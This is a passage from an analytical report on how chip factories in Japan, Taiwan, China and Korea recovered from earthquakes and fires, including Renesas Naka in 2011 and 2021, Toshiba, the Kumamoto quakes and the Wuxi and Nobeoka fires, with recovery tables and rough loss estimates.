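There is no similar factory that had to recover alone to compare with Naka, so the best evidence that outside help sped up the recovery comes from particular tasks. A manufacturer's priority service on 150 pumps and a ministry's search for missing technicians plausibly saved time that Renesas could not have saved by itself. An interviewee from Mitsubishi Electric, which had no obvious reason to flatter Renesas, said Renesas couldn't have recovered with its own resources.

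A crude calculation can also suggest the size of the effect. If the outsiders' 80,000 person-days were all necessary and Renesas could have hired only half as many people per day, the same work would have taken 130 days instead of 65, and the restart would have come about two months later. That is within the one to three months suggested by the company's changing forecasts. The calculation assumes that labour set the pace throughout, which was not true in the last phase, and leaves out the possibility that a smaller crew would have wasted less effort.

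The forecasts are also a problem, because a cautious first estimate makes any recovery look fast. Nissan's engine plant at Iwaki, which the same earthquake damaged, shows how hard it is to tell a fast recovery from a cautious forecast. Its manager told the Michigan seminar that full recovery was expected to take six months and took about two. Nissan's suppliers had sent 210 workers, so mutual aid may explain the speed here too. But the chip factory and the engine plant both started with a six-month forecast despite having little in common, so six months may just be what managers guess when a factory is badly damaged.

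Renesas treated its forecasts as provisional. Its interviewee called the schedule a moving target and said the planners kept asking what extra resources would allow an earlier start. Each forecast therefore assumed only the people and parts available at the time. An earlier start than forecast, after more people arrived, is evidence that they helped, even if some of the improvement came from better information about the damage.

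Apart from the forecasts, we can also judge the rescue's speed by the work done. The 1,700 pieces of equipment that the retired official counted come to about 26 a day over 65 days. That rate is impressive, but we can't tell from it how fast Renesas would have worked with ordinary contractors.

### The problem of studying a success

Olcott and Oliver selected companies that the earthquake had badly affected and gave most attention to Renesas. Naka had already produced test wafers by the time their interviews began in May, so the researchers were asking people to explain a recovery that was visibly going well.

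The lack of failed rescues to compare matters more for the claim about sensemaking than for the simple claim that extra workers help. A failed rescue might also have had a large room, progress charts and two meetings a day, so there is no way to know how much those practices contributed. The choice of interviewees also limits the evidence. They were senior people, and one who praised the Upper Group had been a member of it. None of the five companies was in the study as a supplier of chipmaking tools, so the study largely leaves out the technicians who repaired the machines.

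The best reason to trust the study is that the interviewees spoke before they knew the final result, since Naka did not restart until June and supply did not return to normal until September. That should have limited hindsight bias, though pride may still have affected their accounts. Matsuo's account also stresses parallel work and close project management, but it is only weak confirmation because he too relied on Renesas executives.

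Olcott and Oliver believe companies outside Japan could cooperate similarly. Where trust is weaker, they suggest that firms agree in advance how to share costs, and perhaps rehearse a recovery together. Their American examples are a brokerage firm after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a church in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, neither of which had to repair precision machinery. A somewhat closer case comes from the Michigan seminar. In April 2011 a tornado destroyed part of the roof and walls of a Toyoda Gosei car-parts factory in Kentucky. A customer's introduction helped the company get a large generator when it expected to be without power for at least three days, and its president listed support from customers and suppliers among the reasons it recovered well ahead of forecast. The workforce was in America, but the owner was a Japanese supplier with the same sort of customer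 relationships, so the case is limited evidence of how companies outside Japan would cooperate.

### Hitachi Chemical's abandoned plant

The study includes one plant that Hitachi Chemical abandoned because of the risk of contamination from the nearby Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, where the tsunami had caused a major accident. The company had the same kind of relationships that had brought helpers to Naka, but those relationships were no use because people could not safely enter the plant to repair it.

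Goodwill helped Hitachi Chemical make some of its products elsewhere. Fellow members of the Carbon Association, an industry body, produced material for it, and its engineers went to other companies' factories to use their machines. Hitachi Chemical also gave work to competitors without formal contracts, at the risk of revealing manufacturing secrets. The company's interviewee called this "a bitter pill to swallow", but the company supplied parts for Japan's high-speed trains and did not want the trains to stop.

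These arrangements fell well short of replacing what Hitachi Chemical had lost. Its sales of carbon products fell sharply in the year to March 2012 because new production lines could not make up for those inside the nuclear hazard zone, according to MarkLines' *Hitachi Chemical Co., Ltd. Business Report FY2012*. Sales of brake friction materials also fell sharply, partly for the same reason and partly because of the floods in Thailand. The company planned to spend 3.5 billion yen between May and October 2011 on new equipment to make friction materials at a group company, Namie Japan Brake. A replacement plant made up the lost volume only in the following year, according to MarkLines' *Hitachi Chemical Co., Ltd. Business Report FY ended Mar. 2013*. Hitachi Chemical also received 4.9 billion yen in compensation from the power station's owner.

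A manufacturer in Hirono, another town near the power station, fared differently because it could get a few people inside. In an account published by MHLW, Japan's health and labour ministry, the company says selected staff entered with special permission and measured radiation every three days. A sister company that handled radioactive materials gave them expert support. After about a month, most of the iodine-131, a strongly radioactive isotope with a half-life of eight days, had decayed. Five people in protective suits then began decontaminating and clearing the factory, and more workers gradually returned. The factory was fully working again in October.

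The earthquake had done less damage at Hirono than the company expected, but recovery took about seven months. Renesas restarted the far more heavily damaged Naka factory in less than three months. The factories are too different for an exact comparison, but five people in protective suits at Hirono could not work nearly as fast as 2,500 people working in shifts at Naka.

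## Repeated earthquakes at the same factories in Japan and Taiwan

Several chip factories have stopped for more than one earthquake. Between earthquakes the owners braced ducts, stocked spare parts and rehearsed, and most of the later stoppages were much shorter. Satoshi Oyama, a semiconductor consultant, went through three major earthquakes at a Fujitsu factory. In News On Japan's *Will Kumamoto Quake Drive Overseas Chipmakers Away?* (2026), he says plants generally recover faster from a second earthquake than from the first, and faster still from a third, because their owners improve the manuals each time.

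Companies can also become complacent after an earthquake that does them little damage. Toshiba (2025) says this happened to it for years after its plant in Hyogo escaped major damage in the 1995 Kobe earthquake. Until 2011, the company's precautions went little further than evacuation drills and fixing tools and shelves in place.

The main problem with these comparisons is that many of the later earthquakes also shook the factories less.

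### Magnitude and shaking

Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake at its source, and each extra unit means about 32 times as much energy. What damages a fab is the motion of the ground beneath it, which also depends on distance, depth and soil. Engineers often measure that motion as peak acceleration in gals (981 gals equal the pull of gravity). Japan also uses an intensity scale from 0 to 7, on which 5 and 6 each have a lower and an upper class. The instruments calculate intensity roughly as

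*intensity = 2 × log₁₀(acceleration in gals) + 0.94*

after filtering the signal. Each class between lower 5 and upper 6 is half a unit wide, so one class up means about 1.8 times the acceleration.

Earthquakes at two Toshiba plants show that magnitude can be a poor guide to how long a plant takes to recover. A magnitude 6.6 earthquake stopped the Oita plant in January 2022, and a magnitude 7.6 earthquake stopped the Kaga plant in January 2024. The second released about 32 times as much energy, but peak acceleration was similar (304 gals at Oita and 341 at Kaga), and the plants took 36 and 35 days to recover. Magnitude still matters to some extent, because large earthquakes shake for longer. Toshiba notes that the shaking lasted longer at Kaga than at Oita and did more damage to exhaust ducts.

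Times in the table are in days from the main shock. A dash means there is no reliable figure. The intensities for Sony, Kawashiri and JASM (TSMC's Japanese subsidiary) are readings for the surrounding town or city ward, so the shaking at each factory may have differed somewhat.

| Factory and date | Magnitude | Shaking | Main damage | First restart | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas Naka, March 2011 | 9.0 | – | Building, utilities, most tools | 82 days (mass production) | About 6 months (90% of capacity) |
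| Renesas Naka, February 2021 | 7.3 | – | – | 2 to 3 days | 8 days |
| Renesas Naka, March 2022 | 7.4 | – | Some tools, unfinished wafers | 1 day (test lines) | 10 days |
| Toshiba Iwate, March 2011 | 9.0 | Lower 6, 827 gals | Roof frames, ceilings, ducts, tools | – | 80 days |
| Toshiba Oita, January 2022 | 6.6 | Upper 5, 304 gals | Quartz parts | 23 days (wafer input) | 36 days |
| Toshiba Kaga, January 2024 | 7.6 | Upper 5, 341 gals | Ducts, quartz parts | – | 35 days |
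| Sony Kumamoto, April 2016 | 7.3 | Lower 6 | Upper floors | 35 days (wafer processing, planned) | 3.5 months |
| Sony Kumamoto, July 2026 | 7.1 | Upper 5 | Nothing major | 7 days | About 18 days (planned) |
| Renesas Kawashiri, April 2016 | 7.3 | Lower 6 | – | 6 days | 36 days |
| Renesas Kawashiri, August 2016 | 5.2 | – | Wafers inside tools | 1 day | 2 days (planned) |
| Renesas Kawashiri, July 2026 | 7.1 | Upper 6 | Wall cracks, water leaks | 7 days | 26 days |
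| JASM, July 2026 | 7.1 | Upper 5 | Tools needing calibration | – | 6 to 7 days |
| Hsinchu fabs, September 1999 | 7.3 | – | Power supply, quartz parts | Several days | About 2 weeks for most |
| TSMC Tainan, February 2016 | 6.6 | – | Tools, unfinished wafers | – | – |
| TSMC, all sites, April 2024 | 7.2 | About 5 at Hsinchu | Unfinished wafers | Hours | 3 days (tools) |
| TSMC, mainly Tainan, January 2025 | 6.4 | – | Unfinished wafers | – | – |

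"Full recovery" usually means that wafer input is back to normal. But Toshiba uses it to mean a return to its earlier operating rate, and TSMC's figure for 2024 is based on tools.

### Naka in 2021 and 2022

Besides setting its one-month target for restarting, Renesas reviewed its whole continuity plan after 2011, wrote clearer recovery procedures and strengthened its sites against earthquakes, according to a Japanese government case study. It also sped up an earlier plan to make each product at more than one site, partly because customers had begun asking for at least two factories that could mass-produce their chips.

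The first big test came late on 13 February 2021, when an earthquake off Fukushima stopped the factory. Renesas began supplying wafers to the line again on 15 February and planned to restart the cleanroom the next day, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 2- Impact of the February 13 Earthquake* (2021). It forecast full wafer input in about a week, and Renesas' *FINAL UPDATE- Impact of the February 13 Earthquake* (2021) confirmed that it got there on 21 February. (A fire in March stopped part of the factory again, for an unrelated reason.)

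The earthquake of 16 March 2022 did more harm. Renesas (2022) reported that the factory lost power briefly and that staff began checking the cleanroom the next morning. Test lines were running later that day, and Renesas' *UPDATE 2* (2022) predicted full wafer input by 23 March. But some tools failed, and the factory was at only about 50% on that date. It reached 100% on 26 March, ten days after the earthquake.

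Customers lost more than ten days' output. Renesas' *UPDATE 4 (FINAL)* (2022) put the combined loss from ruined wafers and reduced production at about two weeks' output on the 200 mm line and three weeks' on the 300 mm line. Even if the 300 mm line had made nothing for ten days, that would explain only ten of the 21 days lost, so the other 11 or more must have come from work in progress that the earthquake ruined. If wafers spend two to three months in the fab, the line holds 60 to 90 days' worth of them, and the earthquake may have ruined roughly an eighth to a fifth of those.

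Losses at two other Renesas plants were smaller. Takasaki, which also processes wafers, was back to full input in a week and lost about ten days' production. Yonezawa, an assembly and test plant, took four days and lost about two days' production.

These recoveries are impressive compared with 2011, but they are weak evidence about the one-month target. Both earthquakes began off Fukushima, well to the north of Naka, and the intensity of upper 6 that Renesas quoted in 2022 was the highest reading anywhere, not the reading at the factory. Power also returned much sooner, which was due more to the power company than to Renesas. Naka's cleanrooms had no power for more than a week in 2011, while the 2022 blackout was over by the next day.

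### How a fab protects itself

The simplest protection is to anchor the tools to the floor. An anchored tool cannot slide into its neighbour, tear its pipes or fall over. But the anchor also passes the floor's movement into the machine, and fragile parts inside can still break. In 2011, anchoring kept most of the tools at Toshiba's Iwate plant roughly in place, but the shaking broke the quartz parts of its furnaces, the positioning units of its lithography scanners and the insulators of its ion implanters (machines that shoot charged atoms into the wafer).

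Isolation lets the ground move without carrying the machine along. A platform with sliding or flexible supports sits under the tool and turns sharp jolts into slower, gentler movement. Base isolation does the same for a whole building, using bearings between it and its foundations. The isolated object moves further relative to its surroundings, so it needs empty space around it and flexible pipe and cable connections. Toshiba has fitted platforms under many tools since 2011 but could not find room for them everywhere.

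Isolation also works less well against slow, rolling motion, called long-period shaking, which can move an isolated structure a long way. The July 2026 earthquake caused long-period shaking in Kumamoto that reached the highest of Japan's four classes, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2026).

Automatic shutdown relies on an earthquake's fast, fairly weak P-waves arriving before its damaging S-waves. Toshiba's system detects the P-waves, brings the scanners to a stable stop and shuts off hazardous gases. At typical speeds of 6 and 3.5 kilometres per second, the S-waves fall behind by one second for about every 8 kilometres from the source. Naka, roughly 180 kilometres from the 2022 earthquake, could have had about 20 seconds of warning. A fab 25 kilometres from the source would have about three, minus the system's reaction time. Shutdown therefore helps least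 in the earthquakes that shake a fab hardest. Even after a shutdown, wafers inside the tools may be damaged. When a smaller earthquake triggered the safety system at Kawashiri in August 2016, Renesas (2016) found no significant damage to the equipment but some damage to wafers being processed.

Toshiba also considers some damage to exhaust ducts unavoidable in a major earthquake, so it designs the ducts to fail at points that are easy to reach and repair. These ducts carry away hazardous fumes, and crews often have to repair them before anyone can work on the tools they serve.

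Spare parts are the last protection, and the Oita earthquake showed how much they matter. The plant's utilities were working again within a day and most of its tools within about two weeks. But the full recovery took 36 days, mainly because Toshiba had to find replacements for broken quartz parts in furnaces that had no isolation platforms. Other Toshiba plants had many of the parts, but staff lost a lot of time checking specifications and part numbers. On these figures, a complete stock on site might have saved up to three weeks. (The recovery still beat the forecast. Toshiba's *Impact of Earthquakes in the Kyushu Area* (2022) gives an earlier estimate of the second week of March for a recovery that came at the end of February.)

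Toshiba then built up its stocks and set up a shared database of parts. When the Kaga plant stopped two years later, quartz broke again, but replacements came much faster. This time the ducts caused the delay, because the earthquake struck on New Year's Day, when repair workers were hard to find. Crews also lacked scaffolding and lighting in the cramped spaces where the ducts ran. Work on the tools could not start for 21 days.

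The better parts stock did not make the Kaga recovery noticeably shorter than Oita's, although it may have prevented a longer one. A fab has to repair both its ducts and its furnaces before it can run normally, so fixing the cause of one delay may save little time if another repair takes just as long.

### Kumamoto in 2016 and 2026

The earthquakes in Kumamoto, a prefecture in southwestern Japan, are the closest thing to a repeated experiment. Two struck on 14 and 16 April 2016, with magnitudes of 6.4 and 7.3 according to Evertiq's *Sony's image sensor plant offline following earthquake*. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit many of the same factories on 28 July 2026.

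Sony's plant in Kikuyo, which makes image sensors for cameras, improved greatly. The 2016 earthquake mostly damaged the upper floors, where staff tested and assembled the chips, and Evertiq (2016) reported that the wafer cleanrooms below were not significantly damaged. Even so, Sony resumed testing only on 9 May and planned to restart wafer processing from 21 May, according to CDRinfo's *Sony To Resume Wafer Processing Operations After Earthquake* (2016). Full recovery took three and a half months.

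In 2026 Sony began a staged restart after seven days and expected to be back to normal by mid-August. Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026) reported full operations in its 20 August headline, but the article itself gives only the mid-August forecast. Jiji Press' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations* (2026) gave a more cautious forecast of full recovery within a month. It credits Sony's repeated drills and new site-inspection rules, but also says damage across Kumamoto's chip plants was limited compared with 2016.

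The difference was much smaller at Renesas's Kawashiri factory in Kumamoto City, where the first restart took a day longer in 2026 than in 2016 and full recovery took ten days less. Renesas's *UPDATE 8 (FINAL)* (2016) reported that, after the 2016 main shock, the factory restarted some processes on 22 April and reached full wafer input on 22 May, as planned. In 2026, Renesas (2026) found cracked walls and water leaks that had cut off the pure water, but power and air conditioning worked and the cleanroom stayed clean. Production restarted on 4 August, one day ahead of plan, and Renesas's *Update 5 (FINAL)* (2026) reported full wafer input on the evening of 23 August.

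Differences in shaking may explain why the two factories improved so differently. Sony's factory is in Kikuyo, and Renesas's Kawashiri factory is in Kumamoto's Minami ward. The Japan Meteorological Agency put both places at lower 6 on Japan's seismic intensity scale in the 2016 main shock. For the 2026 earthquake, the Kyushu office of Japan's land ministry lists Kikuyo at upper 5 and Minami ward at upper 6. So the shaking in 2026 was probably weaker than in 2016 at Sony's factory and stronger at Renesas's.

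Other plants in the area had no major trouble in 2026:

- Renesas's Nishiki factory, further south, restarted on the evening of 29 July even though some ceiling panels had fallen. It was back at full capacity on the morning of 31 July, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2026). The town is not on the ministry's list of places that reached lower 5.
- Mitsubishi Electric restarted equipment at its two power-chip plants, in Koshi and Kikuchi, on the afternoon of 30 July, and was making final adjustments at the start of August, according to the Chinese financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily*.
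- Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking tools in Koshi and Ozu, found no major damage and planned to resume on 3 August, according to TrendForce's *Kumamoto Fab Restart Update* (2026). Oyama had worried about this site more than any other. He says the company has over 90% of the world market for the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive polymer and develop them.
- JASM's utilities were working the day after the earthquake, but TSMC said the strong shaking meant that checking and calibrating the tools would take time. Adnkronos' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations* (2026) reports that TSMC declared the fab back online on 3 August, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) described operations as fully normal the next day.

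JASM's and Sony's factories are in the same town, and the published earthquake intensity was the same for both, but JASM returned to normal in about a week and Sony expected to need more than two. JASM's fab opened in 2024, so its newer building and tools may have helped. The two companies may also have meant different things by "normal".

The surrounding region also recovered fairly quickly, despite at least 39 deaths and damage to nearly 32,000 buildings. *令和8年(2026年)熊本地震におけるライフライン復旧概況（時系列編）* (能島, 焦 and 加藤, 2026) reports that electricity was almost completely restored by 31 July and city gas by 14 August.

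### Taiwan

Several earthquakes have also hit Taiwan's fabs, but none wrecked a major one. In September 1999, an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 on Taiwan's local scale (about 7.6 on the scale most other countries use) killed more than 2,000 people. The chip factories in Hsinchu were about 110 kilometres from the epicentre, and their buildings held up well. Their biggest problem was electricity, because the earthquake had damaged a switching station and transmission towers that carried power from the south of the island to the north.

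The authorities gave the Hsinchu science park priority, and its power came back over several days. Quartz furnace parts had broken, and the power cut had ruined wafers. Most fabs were close to normal after about two weeks, but they spent a good part of that time waiting for reliable power, which more repair workers inside the fabs could have done little to speed up.

The February 2016 earthquake was much smaller but closer to TSMC's fabs in Tainan. The company first said that it would restore more than 95% of the tools there within two or three days and that the earthquake would affect the quarter's shipments by less than 1%. It later found more damage than expected and said that about 100,000 wafers from one fab would reach customers 10 to 50 days late, a much longer delay than the figures for restored tools had suggested.

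In April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast. TSMC recovered over 70% of its tools within 10 hours, and told investors two weeks later that it had recovered all of them by the end of the third day. The earthquake did not cut power or damage any of TSMC's most advanced lithography scanners. TSMC had to scrap some wafers and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion after insurance.

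The January 2025 earthquake had a magnitude of only 6.4 and released roughly a sixteenth as much energy as the earlier one, but it cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. It struck near Tainan, where the company makes many of its most advanced and expensive wafers. The loss was well under 1% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter. TSMC again reported scrapped wafers, without saying how many.

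Anchoring and practice probably helped TSMC bring its tools back quickly in 2024, since its fabs had been through many earthquakes. But intensities were about 5 or lower on the west coast, which has most of Taiwan's chipmaking and is across a mountain range from the epicentre.

### Weaker shaking or better preparation?

Toshiba's recoveries from three earthquakes allow a crude test of whether better preparation shortened recovery, although each earthquake hit a different plant. The Iwate plant took 80 days to recover after a peak acceleration of 827 gals. If recovery time is proportional to peak acceleration, Oita, at 304 gals, would have taken about 29 days with the same preparation (80 × 304/827), and Kaga about 33. They took 36 and 35 days, so on this assumption weaker shaking explains the whole improvement.

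The assumption is probably too simple, because some work takes about as long after a moderate earthquake as after a severe one. For example, engineers have to inspect every tool, whether or not it broke. If 20 of the 80 days at Iwate were fixed and only the other 60 scaled with the shaking, the predictions would be 42 days for Oita and 45 for Kaga. Preparation would then have saved six days at Oita and ten at Kaga. The 20 days are invented, so the calculation mainly shows how much the estimated savings depend on the amount of fixed work, which nobody has measured.

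The kinds of damage are better evidence that preparation helped. Toshiba rebuilt its duct supports and ceilings after 2011, and at Oita the building and utilities had only minor damage. The furnaces without isolation platforms broke much as furnaces had in 2011, while the scanners, which had better anchoring and automatic shutdown, were only somewhat out of alignment. All of these were in the same plant during the same earthquake, so weaker shaking cannot explain the difference. But scanners and furnaces are different machines, and the furnaces' quartz parts may simply be easier to break.

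If Sony met its mid-August target, its recovery time fell by about five-sixths, while the shaking fell by one class, or a factor of about 1.8. If recovery time were proportional to shaking, it would have fallen only from three and a half months to about two. Preparation might explain the rest of the reduction, but so might a threshold for structural damage. Sony had to reinforce the top of its building in 2016, and a slightly weaker earthquake that leaves the structure sound makes that work unnecessary.

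Kawashiri is the most useful case because the shaking there was probably stronger in 2026 than in 2016, yet full recovery took 28% less time. This is hard to explain without better preparation. However, in 2016 a second, larger earthquake interrupted the inspections about 28 hours after the first. Oyama also points out that the chip market was weak in 2016 and strong in 2026, so the company had more reason to hurry in 2026.

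The smaller earthquake at Kawashiri in August 2016 came only three months after the factory had recovered from the April shocks. That was too soon for much rebuilding, but Renesas resumed part of production the next day and expected full wafer input in about two days, compared with 36 after the April shocks. Recent practice may have helped a little, but most of the difference must have come from the weaker shaking, so a faster recovery is not necessarily evidence of better preparation.

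On this evidence, preparation might shorten a recovery by a quarter to a half for a given level of shaking, although that range depends heavily on one factory. The better results at Naka since 2011 probably owe at least as much to milder shaking as to preparation. Naka has not had another earthquake like the one in 2011, so its one-month target remains untested. Kawashiri's restart within a week of an earthquake that registered upper 6 in its ward is encouraging, but Kawashiri had electricity and an intact cleanroom from the start, and Naka had neither in 2011.

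## Fires, power failures and contamination

An earthquake shakes everything in a fab at once, so it is hard to tell which damage determined how long the recovery took. Fires, power failures and bad batches of chemicals affect fewer things at once. Some destroy tools, some only cut the electricity, and some ruin wafers in an otherwise undamaged fab.

### The 2021 fire at Naka

Renesas's Naka factory is again the best-documented case. At 2:47 am on 19 March 2021, five weeks after the February earthquake, a copper plating machine caught fire on the first floor of the building that houses the 300 mm line. The fire was out by 8:12 am, but at 11 pm Renesas still could not confirm that the cleanroom was safe to enter, according to its *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021). The 200 mm line, in another building, operated as usual.

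Renesas first reported that the fire had burned about 600 square metres, or 5% of the first-floor cleanroom, and 11 machines, or about 2% of the line's equipment. The company also found damage to the pure water supply and the air conditioning, and soot had spread well beyond the burned area. The second floor was untouched, but every wafer needed processing on both floors, so Renesas could not make chips on the second floor alone.

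| Milestone | Date in 2021 | Days after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom beams strengthened | 29 March | 10 |
| Cleanroom running again | 9 April | 21 |
| Production restarted, at just under 10% of capacity | 17 April | 29 |
| Last replacement tool delivered | 27 May | 69 |
| 88% of capacity | End of May | 73 |
| 100% of capacity | 24 June | 97 |
| Shipments back to normal (forecast) | Third week of July | About 120 |

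Renesas had forecast a working cleanroom by mid-April and finished several days early. As many as 1,600 people a day from partner companies, toolmakers, materials suppliers and builders helped to clean it, including the spaces under the floor and above the ceiling, and to replace the air filters, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). Toyota and Nissan also sent workers. Crews strengthened the beams in three days, a job that normally takes two weeks, according to a customer alert from Jabil, *Overview and Impact of the Renesas Factory Fire* (2021). The line resumed mass production in 29 days, compared with 87 days for the same line in 2011.

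### The search for replacement tools

The tools took much longer to restore than the cleanroom. By 30 March, engineers had inspected over 90% of the first-floor machines and found another 12 affected by the fire, bringing the total to 23, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021). If the first 11 machines were 2% of the line, the line had about 550 machines, and the 23 were about 4%. Renesas expected to get 11 replacements in April, but expected some others only after June.

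Japan's trade ministry tried to speed this up by telephoning and emailing toolmakers in Japan and abroad, although one official told Reuters, "We can't compel companies to act" (Kelly, *Japan calls for Renesas help from equipment makers at home and overseas*). A ministry director told Taipei Times (2021) that the ministry had asked the toolmakers to give Renesas's orders priority. The industry minister said the government was also talking to equipment makers in Taiwan (The Japan Times, 2021).

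By 19 April the outlook was better. Renesas had confirmed April dates for 17 of the 23 replacement machines, expected one more in May and was still arranging a date for another. It could do without the remaining four for the time being because the new machines had a higher capacity and other factories could do some of the work, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021).

It is unclear how much the ministry contributed to this improvement. Renesas was also negotiating with the same toolmakers, and its customers included some of the largest companies in Japan. Chips were scarce worldwide at the time, and chipmakers everywhere were ordering tools, so getting a machine to Naka early may well have delayed a delivery to another chipmaker.

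The last machine, a polisher that flattens the wafer between layers, still delayed the full recovery. Renesas had aimed for 100% of capacity by the end of May but reached 88%. The polisher arrived on 27 May, and Renesas planned to have it working by mid-June, according to its *UPDATE 9* (2021). The line reached full capacity four weeks after the delivery.

### What the slow ramp cost

Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) confirmed full production on the evening of 24 June, 97 days after the fire and 68 days after the restart. This is probably the recovery of "more than three months" that Singal compared with Taiwan's 10 hours. Deccan Herald's *Japan asks Taiwan manufacturers to cooperate in chip production* (2021) reported that Renesas' chief executive had forecast a return to pre-fire levels in 100 to 120 days. The low end of that range fits the recovery of production fairly well, and the high end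 fits the recovery of shipments.

But the factory did not lose 97 days of output. The loss in each period is

*days of output lost = days in the period × (1 − average share of capacity in use)*

If capacity rose steadily between the reported figures, and if Renesas met its target of 50% for the end of April, the sum looks like this:

| Period | Days | Average capacity | Full days of output lost |
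|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March to 17 April | 29 | 0% | 29 |
| 17 to 30 April | 13 | 30% | 9 |
| 30 April to 31 May | 31 | 69% | 10 |
| 31 May to 24 June | 24 | 94% | 1 |
| Total | 97 | | 49 |

In total, about seven weeks of production were lost. The ramp lasted more than twice as long as the stoppage but lost only about two-thirds as much production, with almost no loss in its last three and a half weeks. For a customer whose chips can be made on the tools that work first, the restart date matters much more than the date of full recovery.

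Renesas put the line's sales at about 13 billion yen a month. Seven weeks' production would be worth about 21 billion yen, or 19 billion after subtracting 2 billion for finished stock. The 19 billion figure falls between the company's estimates of 17.5 billion for a stoppage equivalent to a month and a half and 24 billion for two months.

About three-quarters of the work in progress survived, but Renesas did not expect to ship the surviving wafers from the first floor until about 60 days after the fire, or those from the second floor until about 90. The first-floor wafers were presumably closer to completion, because copper plating forms the wiring, which is done in one of the later stages. By June, Renesas had extended its forecast for the return to normal shipments from about 100 days to about 120.

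### Wuxi, where a 90-minute fire cost months

On 4 September 2013, a fire burned for about 90 minutes at the factory in Wuxi, China, where the South Korean company SK Hynix made DRAM, the main working memory of computers. The company said the fire had not damaged the production tools and would not materially affect supply, according to De Maesschalck (2013), in *SK Hynix plant to resume operations soon*. Within days, the company was talking about returning to full capacity once it had replaced damaged facilities. The analyst Handy, in *SK hynix Revises Outlook on Fire Damage*, thought this contradicted the earlier statement.

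The repair was harder than the first statement implied. In *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January*, Kuo (2013), an analyst at TrendForce, describes hundreds of experts working around the clock to decontaminate the cleanroom. SK Hynix replaced some burned tools with machines from one of its Korean fabs, and when new tools arrived in December, it arranged for vendors to install them in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. Kuo reports that monthly capacity rose from 30,000 wafers in October to 70,000 in November, with a target of 100,000 in December and the full 130,000 in January. By late January, the company expected to reach normal production at the end of that month, nearly five months after the fire (*SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire*, 2014).

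Accounts of the first weeks conflict. *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (2013) reports that partial production resumed after three days, and Handy writes that the second of the two Wuxi fabs had reopened. Evertiq reported that half the plant's capacity was believed to have survived. But Kuo describes a month-long halt, and the October figure is less than a quarter of full capacity. Smoke may have affected the "surviving" half more than people first thought.

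By Kuo's numbers, the factory had lost about 320,000 wafers, or two and a half months of full production, by the end of December (130,000 in the first month, then 100,000, 60,000 and 30,000). If half the plant did run from the third day, the loss was closer to 1.7 months. Either way, it was probably larger than Naka's, although the Naka fire took more than three times as long to put out.

Kuo also says that SK Hynix did not completely rebuild the contaminated cleanroom, so it was uncertain whether yield (the share of chips that work) would return to its old level. A fab repaired this way can return to its former wafer input and still produce fewer working chips.

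The fire cut the world's DRAM supply by about 10% in one month, and prices rose by nearly 20%. SK Hynix's operating profit fell by a third between the third and fourth quarters.

### Nobeoka, which apparently never reopened

Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM) made audio chips at a factory in Nobeoka, in southern Japan, including many of the converters that high-end audio equipment uses to turn digital signals into sound. A fire started on the factory's fifth floor on 20 October 2020. It burned for over 80 hours and brought down part of the roof and walls, according to Pro Tools Expert's *AKM factory fire could affect supply of A to D* (2020).

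AKM's early forecast was apparently about six months, the same figure managers gave for Naka and for Nissan's engine plant in 2011. Six months after the fire, crews were only starting to clear debris from the fifth floor, and AKM needed the consent of the police and fire department to do so, according to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant* (2021). Later that year, the company acknowledged severe structural damage.

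In February 2022, 16 months after the fire, AKM told the audio trade site Strata-gee that it had not decided whether to rebuild. Some of the site's sources expected a difficult renovation, while others said the company had already judged the factory beyond repair. Around the same time, according to Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020*, AKM said that the damage was too severe to identify the cause and that it had moved the plant's employees to other jobs in the group. By then, other companies were making some of AKM's chips.

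The factory was almost certainly not rebuilt. Miyazaki Prefecture's 2025 map of chip companies shows Asahi Kasei making only magnetic sensors in Nobeoka, at a plant that dates from 1993. It lists the group's integrated-circuit subsidiary in the prefecture as a design company without a fab. A missing entry is indirect evidence, but a prefecture advertising its chip industry would be very unlikely to leave out a newly rebuilt fab.

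Including Nobeoka changes any estimate drawn from past recoveries. The average recovery time for Naka and Wuxi is about four months. With Nobeoka included, there is no meaningful average, and the median is Wuxi's four and a half to five months. Some other published recovery times leave out a loss of this kind. After the 2011 earthquake, for example, Toshiba gave up restoring an old small-wafer line at its Iwate plant and concentrated on the newer one, so the plant's 80-day recovery covers only the equipment the company chose to save.

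The reasons for giving up were probably commercial as well as technical. A structurally damaged building has to come down, at least in part, before anyone can rebuild the cleanroom. By the time that work is finished, customers have redesigned their products around other chips or found other suppliers, and the owner has to decide whether it would build a new fab for that product today. The answer may be no for old audio chips. The owner of an AI chip fab would have far more reason to rebuild, but demolition and construction would still take a long time.

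### Fires that never reach the cleanroom

Many fires do no lasting harm to production. In June 2026, two started in gas rooms at the complex in Cheongju, South Korea, where SK Hynix's M15X fab makes high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators. The first, on 1 June, released fluorine and injured at least six people, but the company said production had continued, according to 龙 in *突发！SK海力士清州工厂再度起火，3600人紧急疏散*. Sprinklers stopped the second, on 12 June, from spreading. More than 4,000 workers left the site, but the company said its equipment was running normally, according to 每日经济新闻's *SK海力士核心厂区发生火灾，逾4000名员工被紧急疏散，已是本月第二起* (2026).

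The AI industry was lucky to avoid harm from these incidents. The same article cites an estimate from the market researcher Counterpoint that SK Hynix had 58% of the world market for high-bandwidth memory in the first quarter of 2026.

In Taiwan, a fire on 28 October 2026 hit one of the five sites of Episil-Precision, which grows thin crystal layers on wafers for other chipmakers. The site accounts for less than 10% of the company's capacity, and the plan was to restart its lines within two weeks, according to *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity* (Huang, 2026).

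### Why minutes without power can cost weeks

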